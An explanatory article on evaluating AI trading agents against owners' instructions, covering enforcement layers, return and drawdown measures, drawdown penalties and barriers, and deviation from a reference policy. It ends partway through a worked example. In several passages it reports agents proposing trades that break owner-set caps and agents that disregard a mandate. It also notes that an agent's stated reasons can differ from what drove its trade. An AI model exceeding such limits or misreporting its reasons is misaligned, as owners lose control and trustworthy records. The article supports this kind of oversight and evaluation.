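# Evaluating trading agents that must keep to stated constraints: return, drawdown and deviation from intent

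## What the agent does and what it was told to do

A trading agent is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market and places the orders itself, usually with somebody else's money. Older trading algorithms follow logic that a developer wrote and an auditor can read, but a learned agent has no such written logic because its behaviour comes from training on data. Some learned agents already trade real money, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues report in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models. The chief executive of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, quoted in Ang's *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026), expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. The human traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) disagree, and give the risk of rogue agents as one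 reason.

The owner of the money usually sets conditions on how an agent may pursue profit, such as a limit on shares, a loss at which trading must stop, or a strategy to follow. These instructions, written down so that someone can check trades against them, are the owner's *intent*. An agent can earn a good return without following any of them.

### One decision step

Trading agents work in steps. In Zhao, Fu and colleagues' *LiveMACE* (2026), a test in which language models trade US shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money, a new step begins every four hours. The agent looks up its cash and open positions, reads current and past prices, searches for news, and can run calculations. It then calls a trading tool with an asset, a direction and a size. The tool returns the result, and the agent either trades again or ends the step. The software saves the sequence, and the account carries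 over to the next step with its gains and losses.

An invented example shows how an agent's proposal can differ from what the account ends up holding. An account is worth $10,000, of which $1,300 is in the cryptocurrency ether, and the owner allows no single asset to exceed 15% of the account. The agent proposes to buy another $600 of ether, which would bring the holding to $1,900, or 19%. Software between the agent and the market cuts the order to $200, enough to reach exactly 15%. The exchange finds sellers for only $150 worth, so the account ends up with $1,450 of ether, or 14.5%. The price of ether then rises by 6% while other prices stay the same. The ether is now worth $1,537 and the account $10,087, which puts ether at 15.2%. One line is added to the record, and the next step starts from these holdings.

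The software that cut the order is an *enforcement layer*. Such layers differ in what they check and how they respond to a breach. One system described in the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) applies limits on total exposure, waiting periods between trades and a ceiling on slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained) before it releases an order. In the stock-market test that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues built for *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), the software rejects a rule-breaking order instead of trimming it, and logs the rejection so that the agent's mistakes stay visible.

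### Learning from reward, or following a prompt

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) defines the main terms. The state is the information available to the agent at one moment, the action is what the agent does, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward.

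In one example, an agent has to sell 100,000 shares within an hour. The state includes the shares left, the minutes left and the current price. The action is the number of shares to sell now. The reward is the price received, minus penalties for moving the market and for the risk of holding unsold shares. The agent tries different selling speeds under different market conditions and gradually shifts towards the speeds that earned higher rewards.

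The agent is trained to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an equal reward now.

Some agents learn this way by interacting with a market or a simulator. Others learn offline, from a fixed record of past trades, which is generally harder because they cannot try an action and see what follows. In both cases, what the agent learns depends heavily on the reward the designer chooses. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, trained agents to spread a portfolio over ten exchange-traded funds, with the day's portfolio return as the reward. This reward has no term for a limit on portfolio shares, so training on it alone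 does not push an agent to keep one.

A developer can make a trading agent from a general-purpose language model by writing a prompt that sets out the model's role, the tools it may call, the assets it may trade and the rules it must follow. In one version of their test, Zhao and colleagues put an entire rule book into the prompt and ended with a reminder that "Profit is your primary mission" within the hard rules. The model and the prompt together form the agent's policy, so changing either one changes the policy. Vendors update the models they host, so the version that trades may differ from the one that passed the test. Ren and colleagues add that these agents do not reliably repeat a decision when given identical inputs. The distinction between prompted agents and agents trained on rewards is also becoming less clear, since developers have begun to tune language models directly on trading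 rewards.

### Backtest, paper trading and live trading

A *backtest* replays past market data and lets the agent trade as though the period were happening now. Backtests are inexpensive, repeatable by other researchers, and able to cover long periods. Yıldız and colleagues, for example, fitted their agents on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on more than five years of later data. The main weakness is that the simulator has to assume what would have happened to each order. A poorly designed simulator assumes that every trade goes through in full at the closing price. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls this "implicit execution" and warns against it, because a real order can fail a risk check or time out, or there may be too few sellers to fill it. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter simulator that fills orders at the next day's opening price, charges trading costs, and bars purchases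 of shares that have hit their daily price ceiling.

Another difficulty with backtesting language models is that they may have read about the period in training. Zhu and colleagues gave a model only real ticker symbols and figures derived from prices and trading volumes. The model recommended one share as a "defensive blue-chip", a description that price and volume data do not contain. When they disguised the symbols but kept the numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

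*Paper trading* uses live prices and simulated money. It avoids the memory problem because no model can have read about future prices in training, but the test takes as long as the period it covers. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs for about 30 days in April and May 2026, with $10,000 in each account. The fills are still simulated, which can also cause errors. They discarded one run because the account display lagged behind the trades, so the agent saw no new position after its order and repeated the order several times.

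*Live trading* commits real money, so mistakes cost money. Large orders can move the price against the trader, and a broker or exchange keeps records that the agent cannot alter. Zhu and colleagues, Yıldız and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues did not go as far as live trading.

### Three forms of intent

Intent takes three main forms in the research on these agents.

A *reference policy* is an executable strategy that represents what the owner asked for. At each step, the evaluator compares the agent's action with what the reference policy would do. *When Missing Becomes Structure* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds its reference policy from the buy and sell opinions of online financial influencers. The agent may adjust the size and timing of trades but should stay near the reference.

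A *mandate* limits what the portfolio may hold and leaves the agent free within those limits. Institutional investors write it into an investment policy statement, which the manager and client agree on in advance. The statement lists the permitted asset classes and a band for each. The limits can depend on the *market regime*, a lasting condition of the market. In the mandate of Yıldız and colleagues, for example, equities may make up 80% of the portfolio in a bull market and 30% in a crisis.

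*Rules of conduct* govern how the agent trades. Zhao and colleagues forbid any single order above 20% of the account, and they suspend trading for the rest of the session once the account has lost more than 5% since the previous day's close. Their hypothetical client also dislikes reversals of direction in the same asset within 60 minutes and prefers large changes to be spread over several steps.

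An agent can pass one kind of check and fail another. An agent that puts 30% of an account into an equity fund with one order may stay well under an 80% cap on equities but break a 20% cap on order size. The checks also require different records. Checking a mandate requires only the current holdings, plus the regime if the limits depend on it. Checking a rule against quick reversals requires the timed sequence of orders. Measuring departure from a reference policy requires that policy's own action at every step, or at least the inputs needed to recompute it.

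Written instructions, whatever their form, leave some cases uncovered. Qwen3-Max, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, bought ether up to exactly the 15% its client allowed, and a price rise then took the holding to 15.69%. The model wrote, correctly, that the rules did not cover this case. An evaluator has to decide before the test whether such a day counts as a breach.

### Reward, constraint and preference

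An instruction can set a *reward*, a *constraint* or a *preference*. A reward is a quantity, such as profit, where more is better. A constraint is either kept or broken. The agent should follow a preference where possible but may give it up for a good enough reason.

In their rule book, Zhao and colleagues rank the system's hard limits first, the client's hard rules second and the client's preferences last. For example, a hard rule requires at least 10% of the account in cash, and a preference asks for between 5% and 15%. With 12% in cash, the agent satisfies both. With 18%, it misses the preference, which the client accepts if the agent has identified a market-wide downturn. With 7%, it satisfies the preference but breaks the hard rule, which is unacceptable whatever the agent forecasts.

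Designers often turn a constraint into part of the reward by subtracting a penalty for each breach, because reinforcement learning handles rewards so easily. But if the penalty equals 0.1 percentage points of return, and the agent expects an extra 0.3 points from holding too many shares that day, breaking the limit earns the higher reward. The usual alternative is to bound the expected cost of breaches over time, but Yıldız and colleagues object that this too creates an exchange rate between breaches and returns. A real mandate has no such exchange rate, because a breach is a compliance event however good the quarter was. They therefore count each day as either compliant or not. That seems right for a mandate, but it would be a poor way to score a preference, where the size of the miss and the reason for it both matter.

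An agent can keep many constraints by doing nothing. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues made activity one of the client's preferences, so an agent that stays inactive for two or more steps in a row loses marks unless it can justify waiting.

### Raw proposals and executed trades

The *raw proposal* is the trade the agent proposed, and the *executed trade* is the one made after any correction. Checking the invented ether order against the 15% cap gives a different result at each stage.

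| Stage | Ether, intended or held | Share of account |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proposal | $1,900 | 19.0% |
| Order after correction | $1,500 | 15.0% |
| Executed trade | $1,450 | 14.5% |
| After the price rise | $1,537 | 15.2% |

An evaluator who saw only the executed trade would conclude that the agent respects the cap, while one who saw only the raw proposal would attribute to the account a 19% position it never held. The breach at the end appears in neither entry because it came from a price movement, without any order.

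In a similar case from the test by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-Max held $1,284 of the cryptocurrency solana and requested another $1,512, which would have raised the holding to 27.74% of the account, above the 15% cap. The rule checker flagged the request. The trade ledger contains no matching order or fill, so anyone who audited only the ledger would have missed the request.

Executed trades and the resulting holdings show whether the owner's money stayed within the limits, while raw proposals show whether the agent can keep to those limits unaided. Yıldız and colleagues point out that when a layer corrects every bad order, the guarantee of compliance comes from the layer and is lost if the layer is removed. They therefore tested their agents with no correction, though they still regard such a layer as indispensable in production. If an agent repeatedly proposes forbidden trades, its portfolio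 depends on the layer's corrections as much as on the agent's decisions, so its return is weak evidence about its own policy.

Logging both the agent's proposed trades and the corrected trades does not fully replace a test without correction. Each correction changes the holdings on which the agent bases its next proposal, so the proposals in a corrected run are not the ones it would have made without correction.

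A usable record also needs more than the proposal and the trade. Ren and colleagues list time-stamped inputs, the model version, the mandate check behind each order, any human approval or override, and records from outside the firm. In their fictional example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. They rank the agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence because the stated reasons can differ from what produced the trade. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Regulation only partly fills this gap. European rules require investment firms to keep records of what their trading algorithms do, but the April 2026 US guidance on model risk does not cover agentic AI.

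Suppose the ether account finishes the year up 20% and the log is complete. The owner knows the agent made money, but does not yet know how much of it came from trades the instructions ruled out, or how close the account came to a loss the owner would not have accepted. What must an evaluator measure to know whether the agent did its assigned task well?

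## Return, risk-adjusted return and drawdown

The financial measures all start from the account's *value curve*, its total values v₀, v₁, …, v_T at each recorded time. The return over one step is rₜ = (vₜ − vₜ₋₁) / vₜ₋₁. Each measure reduces the curve to a single number and loses information the owner may care about.

### Six measures and their formulas

*Cumulative return* is the gain over the whole test as a share of the starting value:

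CR = (v_T − v₀) / v₀

Cumulative return depends only on the account's first and last values. An ether account that ends the year up 20% has the same cumulative return whether it climbed steadily or lost half its value in March and then recovered.

*Volatility* is the standard deviation of the step returns, where r̄ is their mean:

σ = √[ Σ (rₜ − r̄)² / (T − 1) ]

Rises and falls count alike, so one very good day raises volatility as much as an equally unusual bad one.

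The *Sharpe ratio* is the usual measure of risk-adjusted return. It divides the mean return above the risk-free rate r_f, such as the yield on short-term government debt, by the volatility:

SR = (r̄ − r_f) / σ

Analysts usually annualise a daily Sharpe ratio by multiplying it by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. An agent that beats the risk-free rate by 0.05% a day on average, with a daily volatility of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05 and an annual ratio of about 0.8. The sampling error of this figure is large in a test of a few months.

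*Maximum drawdown* is the largest percentage fall from an earlier peak. With Mₜ as the highest value reached up to time t:

MDD = max over t of (Mₜ − vₜ) / Mₜ

Maximum drawdown is the measure closest to what an owner experiences while watching the account. It covers only the largest fall and leaves out how long that fall lasted and how many smaller ones there were.

The *Calmar ratio* divides the annualised return by the maximum drawdown. Because the maximum drawdown comes from a single episode, one bad week can halve the ratio.

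*CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the mean return on the worst days, usually the worst 5%. Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, report a CVaR of −4.0% for equal holdings of 30 Nasdaq-100 shares from 2019 to 2023. That period has 1,258 trading days, so the figure is the mean of roughly the 63 worst. CVaR measures how bad those days were but not how they were grouped, so it would be the same whether they came in a row or were scattered over the five years.

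### When the ratios mislead

An account can lose money and still have a positive Sharpe ratio. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, gave 21 language models simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days. The models traded US shares and also contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.2% on Polymarket with a Sharpe ratio of 0.14.

This happens because the ratio uses the ordinary average of the returns, while actual gains and losses compound. An account that gains 50% and then loses 40% has an average return of +5%, but $100 grows to $150 and then falls to $90. The gap between average and compounded returns widens with volatility, and DeepSeek-R1's volatility was very high.

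The Sharpe and Calmar ratios are unsuitable for ranking agents that lost money, because dividing a negative return by a larger volatility or drawdown improves the ratio by bringing it closer to zero. On Polymarket, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 25.7% and GPT-5 lost 24.0%. GPT-5 had nearly three times the volatility and a deeper drawdown (38.9% against 30.5%), yet its Sharpe ratio was far better (−0.49 against −3.02), partly because of its higher volatility.

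### The same returns in a different order

Suppose two agents each start with $100 and trade for four days. Both gain 10% on two days and lose 10% on the other two, but in a different order. The risk-free rate is zero.

| | +10, +10, −10, −10 | +10, −10, +10, −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value after each day | 110, 121, 108.90, 98.01 | 110, 99, 108.90, 98.01 |
| Cumulative return | −1.99% | −1.99% |
| Daily volatility | 11.5% | 11.5% |
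| Sharpe ratio | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the two worst days | −10% | −10% |
| Maximum drawdown | 19.0% | 10.9% |

Both agents have the same cumulative return because it is the product of 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in any order. The mean, the standard deviation and the average of the worst days do not depend on order either. The first agent's account fell from $121 to $98.01, a drop of 19.0%. The second agent's account never rose above $110, so its largest fall was 10.9%.

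If the owner had said that trading must stop after a 15% fall from the peak, only the first agent would have broken the instruction. Of the six measures, only maximum drawdown and the Calmar ratio, which is calculated from it, differ between the two accounts.

### A paper account that beat the index

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far return and drawdown can diverge. It followed a $100,000 paper account at a broker from 11 March to 28 August 2026. The system ranked shares by their gains over the previous one and three months and aimed to hold the top ten. Its design includes two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the wider economy. But fixed rules replaced both throughout this period, so the record does not measure how well a language model trades.

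| | Return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio | Return ÷ drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper account | 34.5% | 26.8% | 1.46 | 1.3 |
| S&P 500 fund | 14.4% | 6.3% | 2.10 | 2.3 |
| Nasdaq-100 fund | 18.2% | 11.2% | 1.66 | 1.6 |
| First day's purchases, held | 18.5% | 11.2% | 1.67 | 1.7 |

The account earned more than twice as much as the S&P 500 fund but came last on every risk-adjusted measure. Most of its lead came in the spring, and it gave up much of that gain in the summer. After a fall of 26.8%, an account must gain 36.6% to regain its peak, whereas after a fall of 6.3% it needs only 6.7%. An owner who could accept a 26.8% fall might reasonably prefer this account to the fund, but one who had set a 20% drawdown limit could not, whatever the final return.

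The system had a risk rule that capped each target position at 25% of the portfolio. Jia and colleagues point out that such a cap controls single positions but leaves the account exposed to falls across a sector or the whole market. Ten fast-rising shares often fall together. An evaluator who checked only the position cap would have found little wrong while the account lost a quarter of its value.

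The return also does not show which part of a system earned it, or whether it only reflects exposure to a rising market. Jia and colleagues later replayed the same months with the language models switched on. When the economic analyst's view set the share held in cash, the simulated return was 58.7%, compared with 59.0% for a rule that always held 5% in cash and called no model. The analyst had recommended 5% on nearly every date.

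These replay figures show that simulated value curves can be misleading. Over the dates they share, the original replay with fixed rules finished 25.8 percentage points above the recorded account. Part of the gap came from 17 sessions in which the real system placed no trades, and part from old holdings that the account had kept. Every measure in this section assumes the value curve is correct, so such errors in the curve also affect the measures.

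### Idle agents, long tests and daily closes

In the stock test of Yu and colleagues, an agent that never trades and holds only cash gets the best possible drawdown, which is zero. Cash has a constant price in the test, so the agent's return and volatility are also zero. Its Sharpe ratio is undefined because the formula divides by volatility.

An agent that is only partly idle is harder to spot. If the first agent in the four-day example had kept half its account in cash each day, its returns would have been +5%, +5%, −5% and −5%. Its drawdown would have dropped from 19.0% to 9.75% even though its choices were no better, and its Sharpe ratio would still have been zero. Drawdown should therefore be reported with the average share of the account held in cash.

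A model can hold cash at the right moment and still have a relatively deep drawdown over the full period. Gemini 2.5 Pro had moved more of its portfolio into cash before US shares dropped sharply on 10 October 2025, and it lost the least of the 21 models that day. But over the full 50 days it had the second-lowest stock return, 1.95%, and the fifth-deepest drawdown, 2.85%.

Maximum drawdown also depends on the length of the test, because adding days to a value curve can raise it but never lower it. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, estimated this effect by simulating profit curves as a random walk with a steady upward drift. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the median maximum drawdown was 0.77 times the annual volatility after one year, 1.01 times after two and 1.37 times after five. At an annual volatility of 10%, the same strategy would therefore have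 a median maximum drawdown of roughly 8% of the starting capital in a one-year test and 14% in a five-year test. One simulated curve in ten had a drawdown of at least 1.32 times the annual volatility within the first year.

*You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2017) gives formulas for the size and length of the drawdown still in progress at the end of a ten-year record, measured from the last peak to the final value. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S, this drawdown has a 5% chance of exceeding about 1.5/S times the annual volatility, and a 5% chance of having lasted longer than about 2.1/S² years. A sound strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 can therefore spend more than two years below its peak through bad luck alone.

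Real strategies depart from the random walk. Landolfi notes that some styles of trading make frequent small gains and rare severe losses, and that volatile days tend to cluster. Two strategies with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility can therefore have different expected drawdowns, so the simulated figures are best used as a rough guide. Comparing agents' drawdowns requires testing the agents over the same dates.

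The third difficulty is that measured drawdown depends on how often the software records the account's value. Suppose an account closes at $100,000 on Monday, drops to $88,000 at noon on Tuesday and closes that day at $99,000. Daily closes give a drawdown of 1%, but the account fell by 12%. Adding more frequent records can raise the measured drawdown but never lower it, so an agent valued once a day has an unfair advantage over one valued every hour.

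Recording only closing values can also hide a broken instruction. By noon on that Tuesday the account had crossed the 5% daily loss limit that Zhao and colleagues set, but the closing values would not show it.

### Drawdown as a limit

An owner can also make drawdown a constraint, such as requiring that the account never fall more than 20% below its peak. Checking whether the account has kept to this limit requires its past values as well as its current holdings. Suppose two accounts hold identical shares and cash, each worth $90,000 today. One peaked at $92,000, so it is 2.2% below its peak. The other peaked at $120,000, so it is 25% below its peak and has broken the limit.

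A checker that runs at every step can test a drawdown limit by storing one extra number, the highest account value so far. Someone evaluating the account afterward needs its full value history, because an account that is within its limit today may have broken it earlier. The instruction must also specify which peak counts, such as the highest value since the account opened or since the start of the year.

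The agent needs the peak in its state too. Without it, the agent can't distinguish the two $90,000 accounts and will trade the same way in both.

### A penalty in the reward

A penalty for drawdown can grow with the depth of the fall. Yerra and Allam used this reward, where Dₜ is the current fall from the peak as a fraction:

rewardₜ = λ (vₜ − vₜ₋₁) / v₀ − c Dₜ²

With λ set to 0.0001 and c to 0.1, the penalty is 0.001 at a drawdown of 10%, 0.004 at 20% and 0.016 at 40%. It quadruples each time the drawdown doubles because the drawdown is squared. A day's gain of 1% of the starting capital adds 0.000001. Taken at face value, these coefficients make drawdown matter far more than profit.

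The trained agent's portfolio still fell 42.5% from its peak in the 2019–2023 test, compared with 36.7% for holding the same 30 shares. It also had a lower return (190% vs. 244%), a lower Calmar ratio (0.56 vs. 0.76) and a slightly worse CVaR. In 2022, when technology shares slumped, it lost 38.9%, while the passive portfolio lost 29.0%.

This comparison shows how little a penalty guarantees. A penalty shapes the policy during training, which ended in 2018 here, and nothing in the reward formula blocks a trade during the test. The comparison does not show that the penalty made results worse, because the passive portfolio is not the same agent trained without the penalty.

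Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, tested a reward from earlier work that includes a target level L for the drawdown:

rewardₜ = k / (1 + e^(−r)) × (e^L − e^MDDₜ)

The first factor grows with the return r, up to a ceiling of k. The second is positive when the drawdown is below the target L and negative when it is above. In the tests, L was the drawdown of a standard portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The average drawdowns of 20 trained agents in the three test periods were 7.3%, 13.4% and 22.4%, compared with 12.2%, 21.6% and 22.5% for the standard portfolio.

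The penalty therefore seems to have helped a good deal in the first two periods and hardly at all in the third, when stocks and bonds fell together. The agents could choose only among stocks, government bonds and the 60/40 mix, so they had no safe asset to move into. Their caution also lowered their annual return, which was below the standard portfolio's in all three periods.

Once the drawdown exceeds the target, the formula gives a lower reward for a higher return if the drawdown stays the same. The second factor is then negative, and a higher return multiplies it by a larger number. With k at 1, a target of 10% and a drawdown of 15%, a flat step earns a reward of −0.0283 and a step that gains 5% earns −0.0290.

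### A barrier in front of each trade

The alternative is to check each trade before it happens. Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this by placing a control barrier function between their agent and the market. With a drawdown limit of δ, the function works as follows.

1. Compute the room left before the limit: Bₜ = δ − Dₜ.
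2. For each share, compute a pessimistic return for the next day, μ − κσ, from the mean and standard deviation of its recent returns. They use a 20-day window and set κ to 1.
3. Apply these returns to the holdings the agent would have after its proposed trade, subtract the trading fee, and obtain a predicted account value and a predicted room B̂ₜ₊₁.
4. Allow the trade if B̂ₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − α) Bₜ. They set α to 0.1, so a single day may use up at most a tenth of the remaining room.
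5. Otherwise, replace the trade with the closest one that satisfies the condition.

If an account has a drawdown limit of 20%, a peak of $100,000 and a current value of $90,000, its drawdown is 10%, which leaves 10 percentage points of room. The predicted room must be at least 9 points, so the predicted value must be at least $89,000. If the pessimistic return on shares is −1.5%, the account may hold at most $66,667 in shares, because a 1.5% loss on that amount is $1,000. An agent that requested $80,000 in shares would get $66,667, ignoring fees.

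If no return ever fell below its pessimistic forecast, the room left before the limit would shrink by at most a tenth each day and the account would never reach the limit. That condition would often fail, because under a normal distribution about one daily return in six lies more than one standard deviation below the mean. However, using the room this slowly leaves a margin for larger losses. In the example, shares would have to fall by more than 15% in one day to take the account past its 20% limit.

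The barrier also depends on the agent being able to make the corrected trade. In the setup of Orra and colleagues, the agent can buy or sell only a fixed maximum number of each share per day, so it may not be able to sell as much as safety requires. Once the account is past the limit, the condition can be met only if a recovery is predicted, and no mix of shares and cash produces that prediction when every pessimistic return is negative.

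On the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index, from January 2024 to September 2025, the full system had a drawdown of 18.0%, compared with 25.9% for a version without the barrier. Their returns were almost the same, at 54.0% and 53.0% respectively, so the barrier did not lower the return in that test. This is better evidence than the penalty studies offer, because the two versions differ only in the barrier.

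In Taiwan the full system still fell 28.4%, about as much as the market index. In a separate test on the Dow shares, Orra and colleagues tried limits from 5% to 20%. Either the limit in Taiwan was above 20%, or the barrier failed to enforce it.

Because the barrier is an enforcement layer, an evaluator should report how often it changed the agent's trades alongside the drawdown.

### What a full guarantee costs

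A limit that holds whatever the market does requires a much stricter rule. De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, require the account to keep at least a fraction q of its peak at every step, with certainty. A 20% limit means q = 0.8. They prove that the agent must then avoid borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares), and must keep the share of the account in risky assets at or below

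1 − q × peak / current value

In the worst case, every risky asset becomes worthless by the next step and only the cash remains, so the cash alone must cover the floor of q times the peak.

For the account worth $90,000 with a peak of $100,000, the floor is $80,000, so the agent may put $10,000 into shares, compared with $66,667 under the barrier. Even at its peak, the account can hold at most 20% in shares, and that percentage shrinks after losses, which slows any recovery. The guarantee holds however far share prices fall, provided that the cash is safe and the agent can rebalance at every step.

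Few owners who set a 20% drawdown limit would accept a portfolio with 80% in cash, so in practice they are asking for a limit that holds in all but extreme conditions. An evaluator should find out before the test which conditions count as extreme, then report any breach along with the market move that caused it.

### Instructions the value curve leaves out

The value curve alone is enough to check a drawdown limit if the records are frequent enough, but most instructions concern what the agent holds or how it trades. Suppose one owner asks for a portfolio of government bonds and another asks for technology shares, and both agents buy the same technology shares at the same moments. Their value curves and all six measures are identical. The first agent has disobeyed its owner since its first trade, but detecting this requires comparing its trades with the instruction.

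## Measuring departure from a reference policy

The owner who asked for government bonds could have caught the disobedient agent on its first day by running a plain bond-buying strategy beside it and comparing their positions. Liu and colleagues, whose agents had to follow the opinions of online financial influencers, quantified this kind of comparison with three measures: the unsupported entry rate, the direction reversal rate and the baseline deviation. The fund industry has two older measures of distance from a benchmark, tracking error and active share. These five measures can give sharply different results for the same agent.

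### Three measures of deviation

The three newer measures compare the agent's action aₜ at step t with the reference policy's action bₜ. An action is the position to hold, as a fraction of the account. An action of 0.5 puts half the account into the asset, 0 means no position, and −0.5 is a short position of the same size, which gains when the price falls.

Liu and colleagues derive bₜ from what an influencer publishes. A language model extracts a sentiment and a confidence from the text, and the formula tanh(2 × sentiment × confidence) turns them into a score between −1 and 1. If a positive opinion counts as 1 and the confidence is 0.4, the score is 0.66. A further step converts the scores into portfolio weights and caps each weight. Influencers rarely mention any given share, so 96.29% of the steps in the data have no signal.

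The *unsupported entry rate* (UER) is the share of silent steps on which the agent takes a position anyway:

UER = (steps with |bₜ| < τ₁ and |aₜ| > τ₂) / (steps with |bₜ| < τ₁)

The entry threshold τ₁ is the smallest reference action that counts as a signal. The action threshold τ₂ is the size the agent's position must exceed to count as one. Liu and colleagues set τ₁ at 0.0005, or 0.05% of the account, but their list of settings doesn't include a value for τ₂.

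The *direction reversal rate* (DRR) covers the steps that do carry a signal. It is the share of them on which the agent takes the opposite side, which makes the product of the two actions negative:

DRR = (steps with |bₜ| ≥ τ₁ and aₜbₜ < 0) / (steps with |bₜ| ≥ τ₁)

The *baseline deviation* (BD) is the average gap over all T steps, silent or not:

BD = (1/T) Σ |aₜ − bₜ|

The two rates ignore size, so a short position of 0.001 against a buy signal counts as a reversal, just as one of 0.5 does. Baseline deviation measures how far a position is from the reference, but not in which direction. If the reference holds 0.3, an agent that holds 0.6 and an agent that holds nothing both deviate by 0.3, although the first doubled the position and the second disregarded the signal.

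*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of the same form for language models that trade in a simulated market. It averages the absolute gap between the share of the account in cash and a target share, which is 100% for an agent told to preserve capital, 50% for a balanced one and 20% for one told to seek growth. The paper uses absolute rather than squared gaps so that a few large deviations do not dominate the score. One day with a gap of 0.5 counts as much as five days with a gap of 0.1, whereas with squared gaps it would count as much as 25. An owner who fears one large departure more than many small ones should therefore ask for the largest gap as well as the average.

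### Tracking error and active share

*Tracking error* is the standard deviation of the difference between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's return:

TE = standard deviation of (r_portfolio − r_benchmark)

Definitions of tracking error vary. Hwang and Satchell, in *Tracking Error*, note that some researchers use the term for the difference between portfolio and benchmark returns itself, and that others base it on mean absolute deviations. The choice of definition can affect a manager's fee. Hwang and Satchell mention that Barclays Global Investors agreed to return part of its fee to the pension scheme of the retailer J. Sainsbury if the fund's tracking error exceeded an agreed level.

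They also prove that a forecast of tracking error based on fixed holdings is too low when the holdings vary over the period relative to the benchmark. One set of calculations they cite suggests that realised annual tracking error is roughly double the forecast, while others found a much smaller gap. A trading agent changes its holdings all the time, so an owner who sets a limit on tracking error should check it against realised returns.

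*Active share* compares holdings. Cremers and Petajisto (2007), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, define it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the fund's weights and the index's weights:

Active share = ½ Σ |w_fund − w_index|

In their example, a manager starts with $100 million invested across the 500 stocks in an index. She sells the half of the portfolio she dislikes and puts the $50 million into the stocks she likes, which gives an active share of 50%. The formula halves the sum because each dollar moved is counted twice, once in the stock sold and once in the stock bought.

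Baseline deviation is closely related to active share, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two portfolios' weights. Cremers and Petajisto recommend including cash in that sum for portfolios that contain it. With cash included, baseline deviation for an agent that can hold only one asset and cash is the daily active share averaged over the test. For example, if the agent has 0.6 of its portfolio in the asset and the reference has 0.5, the asset weights differ by 0.1 and so do the cash weights. Half the sum is 0.1, which equals |aₜ − bₜ|.

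Funds with similar tracking errors can have very different active shares. Cremers and Petajisto found active shares from 30% to 100% among funds with tracking errors of 4% to 6%. A manager who swaps many shares within each industry holds a portfolio unlike the index, but the gains and losses from the swaps partly cancel. A manager who moves money between industries may change fewer holdings, but those bets tend to succeed or fail together, which produces large differences from the index's return.

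With a single asset, the agent's return differs from the reference's by exactly (aₜ − bₜ) × the asset's return that day, so the same deviation has a larger effect when the price moves more. If the price doesn't change, even a full reversal has no effect on the agent's return.

Cremers and Petajisto calculate a modified tracking error. They fit a straight line that predicts the fund's returns from the index's returns (both above the risk-free rate), and take the standard deviation of what the line leaves unexplained. This avoids penalising a fund that always keeps some cash. The method works for mutual funds, which almost never sell short, but it would be a serious mistake for an agent that can. Suppose an agent always holds the exact opposite of the reference and cash earns nothing. Its returns are the reference's returns times −1, so the line fits perfectly with a slope of −1 and the tracking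 error is zero, even though the agent's direction reversal rate is 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Depends on how prices moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported entry rate | Actions on silent steps | No |
| Direction reversal rate | Actions on signal steps | No |
| Baseline deviation | Actions on all steps | No |
| Active share | Holdings on one date | Only through changes in the weights |
| Tracking error | Returns | Yes |

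People outside a fund often see only its returns. *Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes* (Danieli, Harris and Pichini, 2020) combines tracking error with two other return-based measures for European equity funds and finds that the combination predicts active share, so returns can to some extent substitute for missing holdings data. Someone testing a trading agent has the log of its positions and rarely needs this substitute.

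### Two agents over six days

In this invented example, the reference policy holds half the account in one asset for three days and then gives no signal for the next three. Agents A and B can hold the asset, sell it short or stay in cash. Cash earns nothing, trading is free, and each position earns that day's return.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset return | +2% | −1% | −3% | +1% | −2% | +3% |
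| Reference position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's position | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's return | +1.2% | −0.4% | −0.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's position | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's return | +1.0% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +0.5% | +1.0% | +1.5% |

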